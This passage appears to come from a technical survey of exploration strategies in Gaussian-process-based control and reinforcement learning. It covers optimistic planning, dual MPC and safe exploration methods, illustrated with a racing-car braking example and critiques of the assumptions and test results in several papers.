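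Their proof uses the following argument. Suppose every true lap time lies within $\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}$ of its mean. The best option is then no faster than its optimistic time, and the chosen option's optimistic time is at least as low. The chosen option's true time is at most $2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ above its optimistic time, so it is at most that much slower than the best option. A trial can therefore lose a lot of time only where the model was uncertain, and such a trial also removes a lot of uncertainty.

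Over $T$ trials, the total loss is at most of order $\sqrt{T\beta_T\gamma_T}$, where $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ trials could provide. For a squared-exponential kernel with $d$ inputs, this bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{T(\log T)^{d+1}}$, so the average loss per trial approaches zero as $T$ increases.

The guarantee needs wide margins. For a finite set of $|D|$ options and a failure probability $\delta$, Srinivas and colleagues set

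$$\beta_t = 2\log\left(\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\delta}\right).$$

With three braking points and $\delta = 0.1$, the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is 3.3 on the second lap and 4.4 on the twentieth. The proof also assumes that the lap times behave like a sample from the chosen GP, or at least are smooth enough under its kernel.

### Optimism about the dynamics

A racing loop usually learns the car's dynamics instead of a list of lap times, so an optimistic planner has to search over plans and plausible models together. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) turns this double search into an ordinary planning problem. Its algorithm, H-UCRL, uses the same kind of extra inputs $\eta$ as OpAx. These inputs, which the paper calls "hallucinated" controls, let the planner choose any next state within the model's error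 bars. Unlike OpAx, which looks for informative runs, H-UCRL looks for runs that could perform well, so uncertainty about a manoeuvre counts only if a favourable outcome would help the task.

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with two alternatives. Greedy exploitation maximises expected performance averaged over the plausible models. Thompson sampling draws one model at random from the posterior and plans as if it were true. In the braking example, Thompson sampling would leave point 0 on the second lap with probability about one half.

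Their main test varies a penalty on large inputs. Suppose that an attempt to swing up a pendulum incurs a penalty of 2 and earns a reward of 10 if it works, and that one in ten plausible models predicts success. The greedy controller averages over the models and gets $0.1\times10-2=-1$, so it does nothing and collects no data that could change this estimate. The optimistic controller uses the model that predicts success and gets $10-2=8$, so it makes the attempt.

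| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up, rewarded only near the top | All equal without a penalty; at the highest penalty only H-UCRL succeeded reliably |
| Robot arm reaching a target or pushing an object, quadratic reward | All equal |
| Reaching a target, rewarded only close to it | H-UCRL ahead, especially at larger penalties |
| Half-cheetah running | H-UCRL learned faster at every penalty, including zero |

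The pendulum result held for both GPs and ensembles of neural networks, while the other tests used only ensembles. Curi and colleagues conclude that greedy exploitation is enough for the quadratic arm tasks, probably because the arm has ample control over its motion and the reward guides it all the way to the target.

Thompson sampling did worse than its theory suggests. Curi and colleagues believe that their ensembles gave good error bars for single steps but too little variety over whole runs. Thompson sampling uses one ensemble member for a whole run, and that member may be optimistic in one region and pessimistic in another. H-UCRL can use the favourable end of the error bar at every step, so it can also plan with a combination of outcomes that no single smooth model would produce.

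H-UCRL has two practical weaknesses. Its guarantee contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in a run. If the factor grows by 10% per step, 100 steps multiply the bound by about 14,000, and a racing lap can have 1,600 steps. The extra inputs also make planning harder. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) implements H-UCRL more simply, by drawing several random values of $\eta$ at each simulated step and keeping the next state that leads to the highest reward. This saves computation, but it can overlook a state that leads to high reward only many steps later.

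### A simpler bonus for uncertainty

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, remove the extra inputs. Their planner predicts with the posterior mean and maximises

$$\sum_t \left[r(x_t,u_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(x_t,u_t)\|\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward. With $\lambda = 0$ this is exploitation, and with a very large $\lambda$ it is pure exploration. They prove that if $\lambda$ is large enough, the sum is an upper bound on the true performance of every policy, so maximising it is a form of optimism. Their regret bound also avoids the exponential factor.

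But the proof needs a very large $\lambda$. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, give it as $R_{\max}T\beta/\sigma_n$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $T$ the number of steps and $\sigma_n$ the noise level. With $R_{\max}=1$, $T=100$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_n=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 2,000. A standard deviation of 0.01 would then count 20 times as much as the largest possible reward for that step. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues tune $\lambda$, which gives up the guarantee.

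The bonus is also less selective than H-UCRL, because it rewards all uncertainty equally. Yet in tests with GP models on a pendulum and on a car that must rock its way up a hill, SOMBRL performed best, followed by H-UCRL and then the greedy methods. H-UCRL needed about three times as much computing time as SOMBRL. Sukhija and colleagues think H-UCRL did worse than SOMBRL because its planning problem is hard to solve.

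They also tested the bonus on a real radio-controlled car, which had 20 runs to learn a parking manoeuvre that involved drifting. The model was a Bayesian neural network with a physics-based prior rather than a GP. In simulation, the greedy and optimistic versions did about equally well when the reward guided the car throughout the manoeuvre, but the greedy version fell behind as the reward became sparser. On the real car with the sparse reward, the optimistic version learned the task, while the greedy version succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay at the starting position.

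A racing loop rarely faces such a severe stall, because it already completes laps and can measure every tenth of a second it gains. Optimism made little difference in the dense-reward tests, which resemble racing more closely. The most important stall in racing occurs when the model wrongly predicts that a faster line is slow, and the experiments did not isolate that case.

Optimism can also fail if the car changes between runs, for example because its tyres wear. Iten and colleagues point out that the GP variance measures only the lack of data, so it stays low where old measurements have become wrong, and the bonus does not encourage the controller to return there. They propose clearing the data periodically or keeping only the most recent runs, which raises the variance and with it the bonus. In a GP test on a pendulum whose maximum torque dropped partway through learning, both methods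 recovered good performance, while SOMBRL with all the old data did not adapt. *UBP2* (2026) extends optimistic planning to tasks where the controller must also learn the reward.

### Exploration from the shape of the cost

A controller can explore without an exploration bonus if its cost function stops rising at some distance from the target. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) use such a cost in PILCO, a method that learns to control a system from scratch. PILCO begins with a run of random inputs and fits a GP to the dynamics. It then predicts a Gaussian distribution for the state at each future step, adjusts the controller's parameters to reduce the expected total cost, and runs the updated controller. On a real cart with a hanging pole, it learned to swing the pole up and balance it from 17.5 s of experience.

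*Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), a longer account of PILCO, explains why this controller explores. At distance $d$ from the target, the cost is

$$c = 1-\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right),$$

which is close to 1 everywhere far away. If the predicted state is Gaussian in one dimension, with its mean at distance $m$ from the target and standard deviation $s$, the expected cost is

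$$1-\frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+s^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2(\sigma_c^2+s^2)}\right).$$

Let $\sigma_c=1$. Three units from the target, a nearly certain prediction with $s=0.1$ has an expected cost of 0.99, while an uncertain one with $s=2$ has an expected cost of 0.82. The uncertain prediction has the lower expected cost because the state might be close to the target, and the cost can rise only slightly if it is farther away. At the target, the expected costs are 0.005 and 0.55, so minimizing expected cost favors certainty. With a quadratic cost, the expected value is $m^2+s^2$, so uncertainty always increases it.

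This preference helps learning, but it does not come from the value of information, because PILCO favours an uncertain run for the chance that the run itself succeeds and would do so even if it could never use the data again. The preference is also easy to cancel. In the numerical example, an input penalty above 0.17 would make the certain state preferable again. Curi and colleagues accordingly class PILCO as a greedy method, and penalties of this kind stopped greedy controllers from learning the swing-up. Minimising expected lap time creates no such preference for uncertainty, because each extra second counts as much as the last and the controller therefore ranks lines by their mean times.

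### Planning for future learning

In dual control, the value of information depends on its effect on later decisions. An implicit dual controller estimates this effect by predicting how future measurements will change its model and later inputs. Klenske and Hennig revive a method of this kind from the 1970s. They combine the physical state and the unknown parameters into one larger state, so that planning covers both.

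Their algorithm first computes a certainty-equivalent trajectory from the mean model. It then builds a quadratic approximation of the future cost around this trajectory, including the cost of the remaining uncertainty and the effect of future measurements on that uncertainty. It repeats the calculation for different values of the current input and applies the one with the lowest total cost. It can choose an input that probes the system if the resulting knowledge lowers the cost of later steps by more than probing raises the current cost. The algorithm needs no weight on exploration because information and performance are already in the same units.

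The planner has to look at least two steps ahead, since a measurement after the last decision cannot improve anything. This is a serious limit in racing, because an MPC that plans a second or two ahead cannot count the time a measurement will save on the next lap, which is most of the measurement's value. Klenske and Hennig note that simpler methods, such as exploration bonuses and Thompson sampling, can perform well when a task restarts repeatedly with unchanged dynamics. They see the greatest need for dual control in a single continuing run, where the controller cannot rely on returning to a known state.

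An explicit dual controller instead adds a term for information to its objective. In December 2025, Mahmoudi Filabadi, Crevecoeur and Lefebvre (2025), in *Gaussian Process Dual MPC using Active Inference*, derived such a term from active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action as the minimisation of a quantity called free energy. At each predicted step, their MPC minimises

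$$c(x,u)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i\log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i^2(x,u)}{\sigma_{n,i}^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is the ordinary control cost and $i$ runs over the components of the state. As the GP becomes more certain, the second term fades and the controller returns to ordinary control.

The derivation sets $\gamma$ to 1, but this does not determine how much exploration is right, because the derivation also takes $e^{-c}$ to be the relative probability of a desired outcome. Multiplying the cost by ten therefore makes information ten times less important. Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues make $\gamma$ adjustable and use a value of 5 for their vehicle tests. They also sum the information from separate steps as if neighbouring measurements were independent, because the exact term would not allow dynamic programming.

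In a one-dimensional test, the controller had to move a system from 3 to 0 with five initial measurements. It reached the target with the information term but not without it. In the vehicle tests, a simulated car with six state variables either changed lanes or followed an infinity-shaped path. The table shows the total error for models that store different numbers of measurements.

| Stored measurements | Lane change, $\gamma=0$ | Lane change, $\gamma=5$ | Path, $\gamma=0$ | Path, $\gamma=5$ |
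|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.36 | 62.68 | 91.33 | 72.55 |
| 30 | 63.37 | 61.93 | 48.72 | 41.78 |
| 60 | 61.81 | not reported | 5.83 | not reported |
| True model | 61.53 | | 5.78 | |

Exploration reduced the error on the path by 21% with 10 stored measurements and by 14% with 30. A larger data set helped far more. With 60 measurements and no exploration, the error was almost as low as with the true model. Each test began with as many random measurements as the model could store, so the larger models also started with better information. Exploration therefore seems to help more when the controller starts with less information. Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues leave safety constraints to future work.

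### A spending limit for exploration

A weight such as $\gamma$ is hard to choose because it is not obvious how much lap time or tracking error to trade for a unit of information. Soloperto and colleagues proposed a framework that instead lets the controller explore freely as long as its planned control cost stays within a set limit.

Baltussen, Heemels and Katriniok (2025), in *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties*, apply this framework to a GP-based MPC. At each step $k$, the controller first solves the ordinary control problem, whose lowest cost is $J^B_k$. It then solves a second problem that maximises information, with a control cost of $J^B_k+\Delta_k$. The extra cost $\Delta_k$ must satisfy

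$$\Delta_k \le \bar\beta\max(J^+_k,0)+\bar\gamma+Y_{k-1}.$$

Here $J^+_k$ is the amount by which the new baseline $J^B_k$ is lower than the cost of the previous step's plan. To explore, the controller may plan for a cost above the baseline by a share $\bar\beta$ of this improvement, plus a fixed allowance $\bar\gamma$. Any unused amount is added to the balance $Y_k$ for later use. For example, suppose $\bar\beta=0.5$, $\bar\gamma=0$ and the balance is zero. If the previous plan's cost was 10 and the new baseline is 8, the controller can plan for a cost of up to 9. If it chooses 8.6, it carries 0.4 forward. A second constraint can cap the extra cost at any single step.

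Baltussen and colleagues set $\bar\beta=1$ and $\bar\gamma=0$ and leave single steps uncapped. Exploration then depends entirely on past improvement and falls to zero as the control cost settles. They measure information as the sum of the GP's posterior variances along the planned path. Many GP-based controllers fix these variances before optimising the inputs, but theirs recalculates them for every candidate plan, so it can account for differences in uncertainty between paths.

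At each step, the controller also makes two plans that start with the same input. The first, the performance horizon, uses the GP for prediction and tightens the constraints by two predicted standard deviations. The second, the contingency horizon, uses the nominal model and allows for the worst possible disturbance. It has to keep the system within its limits and bring it to a set of states where a backup controller can hold it. The controller applies only the shared first input before planning again, so the performance plan can be less conservative as long as a robust contingency plan exists.

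The test system was a simulated 1 kg mass on a spring with a damper. The true spring softens as it stretches, so at a displacement of 1 m it pulls with 0.12 N instead of the 0.33 N in the nominal model. The controller had to move the mass to 1 m and, after 5 s, to 1.095 m, which is 5 mm from a hard limit. Baltussen and colleagues compared four controllers by their steady-state error, the error that remains after the system has settled.

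| Controller | Error at 5 s | Error at 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC without learning | 2.74% | 0.48% |
| Active learning, single robust horizon | 3.16% | 3.53% |
| Passive learning with contingency horizon | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| Active learning with contingency horizon | 0.19% | 0.13% |

With the contingency horizon, active learning brought no gain over passive learning. The large improvement came from the constraints. The controller with a single horizon also explored and learned the softer spring, but its constraints were still set for the worst case and kept it away from the target. Baltussen and colleagues call the robust controller's low error at 10 s largely incidental, because the controller pushed too hard and happened to settle near the limit.

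They attribute the missing gain to the simplicity of the problem, which they chose for the sake of analysis. The set-up supports this explanation. The unknown force depends only on displacement, and any controller that moves the mass from 0 to 1 m takes it through every displacement in between. The controller then holds the mass at the target and measures the force where it needs to know it. Holding a position is also a problem of hitting a target, in which a wrong model produces a visible error instead of a stall. They expect active learning to do better in more complex problems that require exploration, but they have not shown this.

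This implementation is also too slow to run in real time. Baltussen and colleagues describe its average solution time of 0.295 s as practical, but the controller has to supply a new input every 0.1 s.

A budget limits the losses from exploration but does not ensure that the controller learns anything useful, because the objective here still weights all variance equally.

### Weighting uncertainty by its effect on the task

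Task-weighted exploration weights each unknown by how much an error in it would degrade the final controller. Wagenmaker, Lee and their respective co-authors have developed this idea for nonlinear systems with a finite number of unknown parameters. If the parameter errors $e$ are small, designing a controller from the wrong model adds a cost of about $\tfrac12 e^\top He$, where the matrix $H$ contains the task weights. If the errors after exploration have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expected extra cost is $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$. The controller chooses the exploratory runs that minimize this expected cost.

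Suppose that a car has one unknown grip parameter in each of two corners, and that an error costs 100 times as much in the first corner as in the second. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ measurements, the expected loss is proportional to

$$\frac{100}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}.$$

An entropy criterion ignores the weights and divides 110 measurements equally, for a loss of 1.84. The best division gives 100 to the first corner and 10 to the second, for a loss of 1.10. The second corner still gets some measurements because the first few reduce the loss so much.

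Calculating $H$, however, requires the true system parameters, which the controller is still trying to learn. In the one-state example, a controller stalled at a gain of $2/3$ with the estimates $a=5/3$ and $b=2$, although both true values are 1. Its data cannot reveal an error that changes $a$ by $2/3$ for every unit of change in $b$. Calculated from the stalled estimates, a small error of size $\delta$ in this direction adds about $\delta^2/45$ to the control cost, a tenth of the $2\delta^2/9$ it adds at the true values. The stalled model therefore gives exploration some value, but far too little. A task-weighted method has to start with some general exploration to get a rough estimate, and should recalculate the weights as the estimate improves.

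The approximation also assumes that the best plan changes smoothly with the model, which is not true in the braking example. Lowering the prediction for point 2 from 9.93 s to 9.92 s would leave the car at point 0, so a weight based on small errors is exactly zero. The plan changes only if the prediction falls by more than 0.43 s, and the prediction is 1.13 s too high. Optimism leads to the faster lap because it allows for errors of that size.

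## The view that safety must set the limits of exploration

In the braking example, an optimistic controller moves straight from point 0 to point 2. On a real track, a car that brakes too late may leave the road, and a faster lap later does not make up for a wrecked car. Supporters of safe exploration would therefore use a run for learning only if the system can stay within its limits under every model that the data still allow.

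Restricting exploration to safe states conflicts with learning because measurements are more informative where the GP's standard deviation $\sigma$ is larger, but those states also need a larger safety margin. With $\sigma_n=0.1$ and a margin of $\beta\sigma$, where $\beta=2$, increasing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1 raises the information gained from 0.35 to 2.31 units and the required margin from 0.2 to 2.

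### How safety margins can stop learning

Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, derive a margin of this kind for MPC. Their controller surrounds the planned path with a tube that contains the real path with high probability. In simplified notation, the size $\delta$ of the tube follows

$$\dot\delta = -a\,\delta + b\,\beta\,\sigma(z) + e.$$

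Here $a$ is the rate at which feedback pulls the system back towards the plan, $b$ converts model error into deviation, and $e$ allows for disturbances. The planned path must stay away from every limit by a distance proportional to $\delta$.

On a long stretch with constant $\sigma$, the tube settles at $\delta=(b\beta\sigma+e)/a$. Let $a=b=1$, $\beta=3$ and $e=0.05$, and suppose a narrow passage leaves 0.5 of clearance on each side of the path. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 in the passage, $\delta$ is 0.35 and the tube fits. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, $\delta$ is 0.65 and the planner has to take a detour.

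When the detour lies several length scales away, driving the detour leaves $\sigma$ in the passage unchanged, so the planner rejects the passage on every later run. Learning stalls even if the GP mean correctly predicts that the passage is safe and faster. The cause is similar to that of the turn-off phenomenon, in which a cautious controller keeps its inputs too small to reveal their effect.

Learning can continue despite the margins if the best permitted plan runs along the edge of the permitted region, because the new data reduce $\sigma$ just beyond that edge and the next plan can go a little further. Dubied and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying near a hill, where the ground creates an unknown vertical force. Their GP started with 52 measurements, few of them from near the hill. Updating the model during the flight, without deliberate exploration, brought the quadrotor to its target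 region 6% sooner and reduced the tracking cost by 9%. A stall is more likely when the intermediate steps bring no gain of their own, because approaching the edge then does not improve the plan.

### Extending a safe set one step at a time

Safe exploration deliberately expands an initial safe set. The controller uses confidence bounds to find out what else is safe, measures there, and recalculates the set.

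In the braking example, a second GP can illustrate this by modelling the distance in metres between the car and the edge of the track. A negative distance means the car has left the track. The GP has a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 m and a length scale of 1, and there is no measurement noise. The engineer allows a braking point only if the predicted distance minus two standard deviations is at least zero.

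Suppose that every braking point up to 2 really leaves 1 m, and that the car always tries the furthest point it may use:

| Lap | Braking point | Furthest point allowed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | beyond 2 |

The car can brake at point 2 on the fifth lap, whereas the optimistic controller did so on the second. If the engineer allowed only points 0, 1 and 2, the car could never leave point 0, because the lower bound at point 1 would be $0.61-2\times0.80=-0.98$ m and repeating point 0 would not change it.

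A gap in the safe settings has the same effect. If braking anywhere between 0.8 and 1.3 took the car off the track, no series of safe trials could lead to point 2, even if it were safe and gave the fastest lap.

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, is an early method of this type. It searches for the best setting while trying only settings that its confidence bounds classify as safe, and later researchers used it to tune robot controllers. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, point out two limits of these methods. Most of them search a finite list of options, and they assume that the experimenter can choose exactly where to measure. That assumption is reasonable for a controller setting, which an engineer can enter before a run, but not for a state such as a particular slide at a particular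 speed, because the car has to get there using dynamics it has not yet learned.

### Keeping a way back

*Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and Krause, 2018) addresses this problem with SafeMPC, a method that needs a backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. At every step, SafeMPC uses the GP's confidence bounds to predict the set of all states the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. Each set must lie within the constraints, and the last must lie inside the backup region.

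If the controller cannot find a new plan at the next step, it finishes the old one, which still leads to the backup region. The system can therefore enter uncertain territory, but only while it has a return path that works under every plausible model.

But the predicted sets can grow very quickly. Koller and colleagues enclose them in ellipsoids and use a linear approximation of the dynamics at each step. A larger ellipsoid makes the approximation worse, which makes the next ellipsoid larger still. When Dubied and colleagues applied this calculation to their quadrotor, the sets diverged after about 1 s. Their own tube stayed bounded because its equation includes the correcting effect of feedback. However, their method requires an engineer to construct a suitable feedback law in advance, which may not be possible for every nonlinear system.

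The backup region also limits how fast the system can move. Suppose a car plans 1.86 s ahead, can brake at up to 10 m/s², and has a backup region that contains only very low speeds. Every plan must then end almost at a standstill, so the car can never drive faster than about 19 m/s (67 km/h). A longer planning horizon would allow higher speeds but would also give the uncertainty more time to grow.

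Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, remove the backup controller. They describe safety by a known function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary, and they limit how fast $h$ may fall as the system approaches the boundary. Their safety filter passes only inputs that respect this limit in the worst case under the GP. When uncertainty is high, there may be no such input. The controller then applies the input with the best outcome under an optimistic estimate and measures the result.

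For example, suppose $h$ may fall at a rate of at most 1. One input could change $h$ at a rate between $-3$ and $+1$, and another at a rate between $-5$ and $+4$. Neither passes the filter, because both could make $h$ fall too fast, so the controller tries the second, which has the higher upper bound. Either $h$ rises and the system moves away from danger, or the measurement rules out much of the optimistic range.

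Capone and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe with high probability if it can measure and react quickly enough. In simulation, a car with cruise control needed about 6 s of frequent exploration before the filter always had a permitted input, and a quadrotor needed about 2 s. Neither left its safe set, but the controllers took a measurement every 0.00001 s, 5,000 times as often as a racing controller that acts 20 times a second. At slower sampling rates, some simulations failed, but fewer than with random exploratory inputs.

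### When exploration may stop

Prajapat and colleagues combine a guaranteed return to safety with a rule for deciding when the controller has learned enough. Their method maintains the set $\mathcal F_n$ of all dynamics models that lie within the GP's confidence bounds after $n$ updates. It keeps earlier bounds in force, so the set never grows.

An exploratory plan must keep the system within its constraints and end in the safe set under every model in $\mathcal F_n$ and every possible disturbance. Under at least one model, it must also pass through a state where the confidence interval is at least $\epsilon_d$ wide.

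This is OpAx's optimism with a safety condition added. As with OpAx, the run is informative even if the real system never reaches that state, because a departure from the predicted path too large to be noise also yields a measurement where the model was uncertain.

Exploration ends when no plan meets both conditions. To be sure that each run yields at least one measurement where the interval is wider than a tolerance $\epsilon_c$, Prajapat and colleagues set the planning threshold to

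$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k.$$

Here $\bar\eta$ is the largest possible disturbance and $H$ is the number of steps in the plan. The constant $L$ bounds how much one step can amplify a difference between two states, and $L_w$ bounds how quickly the interval width changes from one state to another.

The sum can become very large. With $L=0.6$, $L_w=0.5$, $H=31$, $\epsilon_c=0.01$ and $\bar\eta=0.001$, the threshold is about 1.0. The controller could then stop while safely reachable states still had intervals a hundred times as wide as $\epsilon_c$. Disturbances contribute 0.09 of the threshold, and more data cannot remove that part.

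Learning everything within safe reach would also waste runs on manoeuvres that are useless for the task. SageDynX, the paper's algorithm for a particular task, therefore compares two rewards. The optimistic reward is the highest that any model in $\mathcal F_n$ allows. The pessimistic reward is a lower bound on what the controller can earn with a plan that is safe under all the models. Exploration stops once the two differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. For example, with a tolerance of 5 and an optimistic reward of 100, exploration stops if the pessimistic reward is 97, even if many other manoeuvres remain uncertain. If the pessimistic reward is only 90, the algorithm searches for another safe and informative plan, preferably one close to the plan that achieves the optimistic reward. It can replan after each useful measurement without first returning to the safe set, as long as a return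 path exists.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never violates its constraints, exploration ends after a finite number of updates, and the final policy comes within the tolerance of the best reachable one. Here $\delta$ is now the accepted risk of failure. With a squared-exponential kernel, the required number of measurements grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ times a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy, so halving $\epsilon$ requires at least four times as many measurements. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case.

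The guarantee covers only reachable policies, those the controller can get to from its first safe policy by a continuous series of small changes, each of them safe. This excludes some good policies. For example, a stunt car approaching a ditch can safely stop before it or jump it at high speed, but would fall in at any speed between. A controller whose first policy is to stop can therefore never learn to jump by practicing safely. The guarantee also compares rewards only over a finite horizon, so it does not show that the policy is the best over a whole race.

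### The car, drone and pendulum tests

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a car and a drone. The car had four state variables and unknown dynamics, and its model started with 64 measurements. It had to follow a reference path close to the centre line of a track with elliptical borders. The drone had six state variables and flew a heart-shaped path in wind.

They compared SageDynX with two alternatives in these tests. One never updated its model, and the other first explored without regard to the task, for 1,000 steps with the car and 500 with the drone. They measured the accumulated distance from the path of a controller that had the exact dynamics. Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX kept this distance about ten times smaller than either alternative did, and neither the car nor the drone violated a constraint. In a third test, on a pendulum with 27 initial measurements,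 SageDynX also did much better than control without learning.

The tests did not include a controller that updates its model after every measurement but never explores on purpose, so they do not show how much of the gain came from exploration and how much from updating the model. The car also followed a given path, so it did not have to discover a faster line.

The tested program was also less strict than the theory. It can't check a plan against infinitely many models, so it checks a sample of 15 for the car and drone and 50 for the pendulum. The proof for this sampling method requires tightening the constraints further to cover the models outside the sample. Prajapat and colleagues omitted this extra tightening and chose a number of samples that worked well in practice. Ten runs without a violation are encouraging, but at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be up to 26% per run.

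### Invariant sets for a slow industrial process

In process industries, engineers often have a linear model that is accurate near one operating point and a controller that keeps the plant stable there. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) start with such a model and controller in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, and use a GP to model the nonlinear behavior that the linear model doesn't capture.

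Their safety condition uses a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, which measures how far the plant is from its operating point, much like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller can always make $V$ fall, the plant cannot leave the bowl. With the linear model $Ax+Bu$, the GP mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, the condition is

$$\nabla V^\top(Ax+Bu+\mu(x))+\beta\,\sigma(x)\,\|\nabla V\|+\lambda V(x)\le 0.$$

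The first term is the predicted rate of change of $V$, the second allows for the model's possible error, and the third sets a minimum rate of decrease. The safe set contains every state in which some permitted input satisfies the condition, and it grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. The calculation covers only one step, so uncertainty does not accumulate as it does in SafeMPC, but assuming the worst case for that step makes the set smaller than necessary.

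Tonini and colleagues first simulated a system with two state variables for 12 rounds. The safe set grew by 27.7% and the model's error fell by 97%, without any violations. Nearly all the growth came between the third and fourth rounds. In the first three rounds, the GP's nominal 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test points, so the bounds used to define the early safe sets were unreliable. The lack of violations in those rounds is therefore weak evidence for the method.

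The second test used a simulated plant with three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. Without the safety condition, the level in one tank fell briefly to 44.8%. With it, the levels stayed within their limits for five rounds lasting about 2,000 s in total.

It is less clear how much the controller's inputs contributed to exploration. Tonini and colleagues describe a term in the objective that rewards uncertainty, but it depends only on the current state. It is therefore the same for every input the controller could choose and cannot affect the choice. The variation in the data must have come mainly from the different targets the researchers set in each round.

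### Making the calculations fast enough

Safe exploration requires computing the GP's variance at every step of every plan the controller considers, and an ordinary GP gets slower with each added measurement. In the three-tank test, the full GP with 200 measurements took 66.5 s per query, although the plant needed a new input every second. An approximation that summarised the data with 20 to 40 points took about 0.03 s. On Dubied and colleagues' quadrotor, updating the model online raised the average time for one iteration of the optimiser from 51 to 89 ms, so only one such iteration fit in the 150 ms the controller had for each decision.

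Approximations are usually faster but lack the error bounds that safety proofs need. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, August 2026) proposes an approximation that has such a bound. The method replaces the kernel with a sum of sine and cosine waves on a fixed grid of frequencies, keeping only the frequencies that matter most. With $M$ such features, the computation needed for a prediction grows in proportion to $M$ and does not depend on the number of measurements.

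Dropping frequencies introduces an error, and the new bound includes it. If $g$ is the unknown function and $Pg$ is the part of it that the remaining waves can represent, then with high probability

$$|g(z)-\mu(z)|\le |g(z)-Pg(z)|+\beta\,\sigma(z)$$

holds at every input $z$. The first term has a computable upper limit, and engineers can make it as small as they like by keeping more frequencies. The dropped frequencies also increase $\beta$ slightly.

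Jagdt and colleagues used this model in SafeMPC to explore with a simulated pendulum, choosing plans with the largest total standard deviation. Over 50 repetitions, the approximate model collected about as much information as the full GP. In a separate timing test with 100 repetitions, its computing time hardly changed as the initial data set grew, and it became faster than the full GP on large data sets.

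The exploration test, though, trained the GP only once, on data from the safe region, and kept both the GP and the safe region fixed while the pendulum moved. The result therefore shows that the approximation chooses similarly informative paths, but not that the controller used the new data to explore further. The timing test did update the GP with each new sample, but it reset the pendulum after each step.

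### What the guarantees assume

These proofs assume conditions that a real system may not meet, and the simulations often satisfied those conditions using information that an engineer would not have.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How the tests met it |
|---|---|---|
| A known limit $B$ on the complexity of the unknown function | It sets the width of the confidence bounds | Jagdt and colleagues estimated $B$ from noise-free samples of the true model error; Dubied and colleagues simply set $\beta=3$ |
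| Noise with limited tails | A few extreme measurements could otherwise mislead the GP | Prajapat and colleagues' pendulum had noise of at most 0.001 |
| A safe starting set and a controller that works there | The system needs somewhere to begin and to return to | Jagdt and colleagues chose a diamond-shaped region around the upright position |

The complexity $B$ is a norm that increases when a function has larger values or changes faster than the kernel implies. The multiplier $\beta$ is at least as large as $B$. Jagdt and colleagues used $B=20$, so their margins were at least 20 standard deviations wide, compared with two or three in most practical controllers. In the braking example, a multiplier of 20 would shorten the first safe step from 0.47 to 0.05. A smaller $B$ speeds up learning, but the guarantee no longer applies if $B$ is below the true value.

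The noise conditions also differ. Sub-Gaussian noise can take any value, but extreme values must be at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. Dubied and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian measurement noise but require physical disturbances to stay within a fixed limit. Prajapat and colleagues require noise to be both sub-Gaussian and bounded, and acknowledge that planning for the largest possible disturbance may be too conservative. They also assume that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within $\epsilon_c$ when the controller is learning a particular task.

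### Guarantees, chance constraints and penalties

Engineers use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength. Prajapat and colleagues prove a type of guarantee that covers the system's entire operation. With $\delta=0.05$, the system has at least a 95% chance of never violating a constraint, if the assumptions hold. Jagdt and colleagues apply a 95% bound to each of the pendulum's two state variables, so their guarantee for the whole system is 90%.

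The chance constraints in ordinary GP-based MPC usually apply to each step separately. A controller with a 95% chance of staying on the track at each step could commit 80 violations on average over a 1,600-step lap. An engineer can obtain a guarantee for the whole run by dividing the permitted risk among the steps, as Tonini and colleagues do in their theorem. But a total risk of 5% over 2,000 steps leaves only 0.0025% for each, which requires much wider margins.

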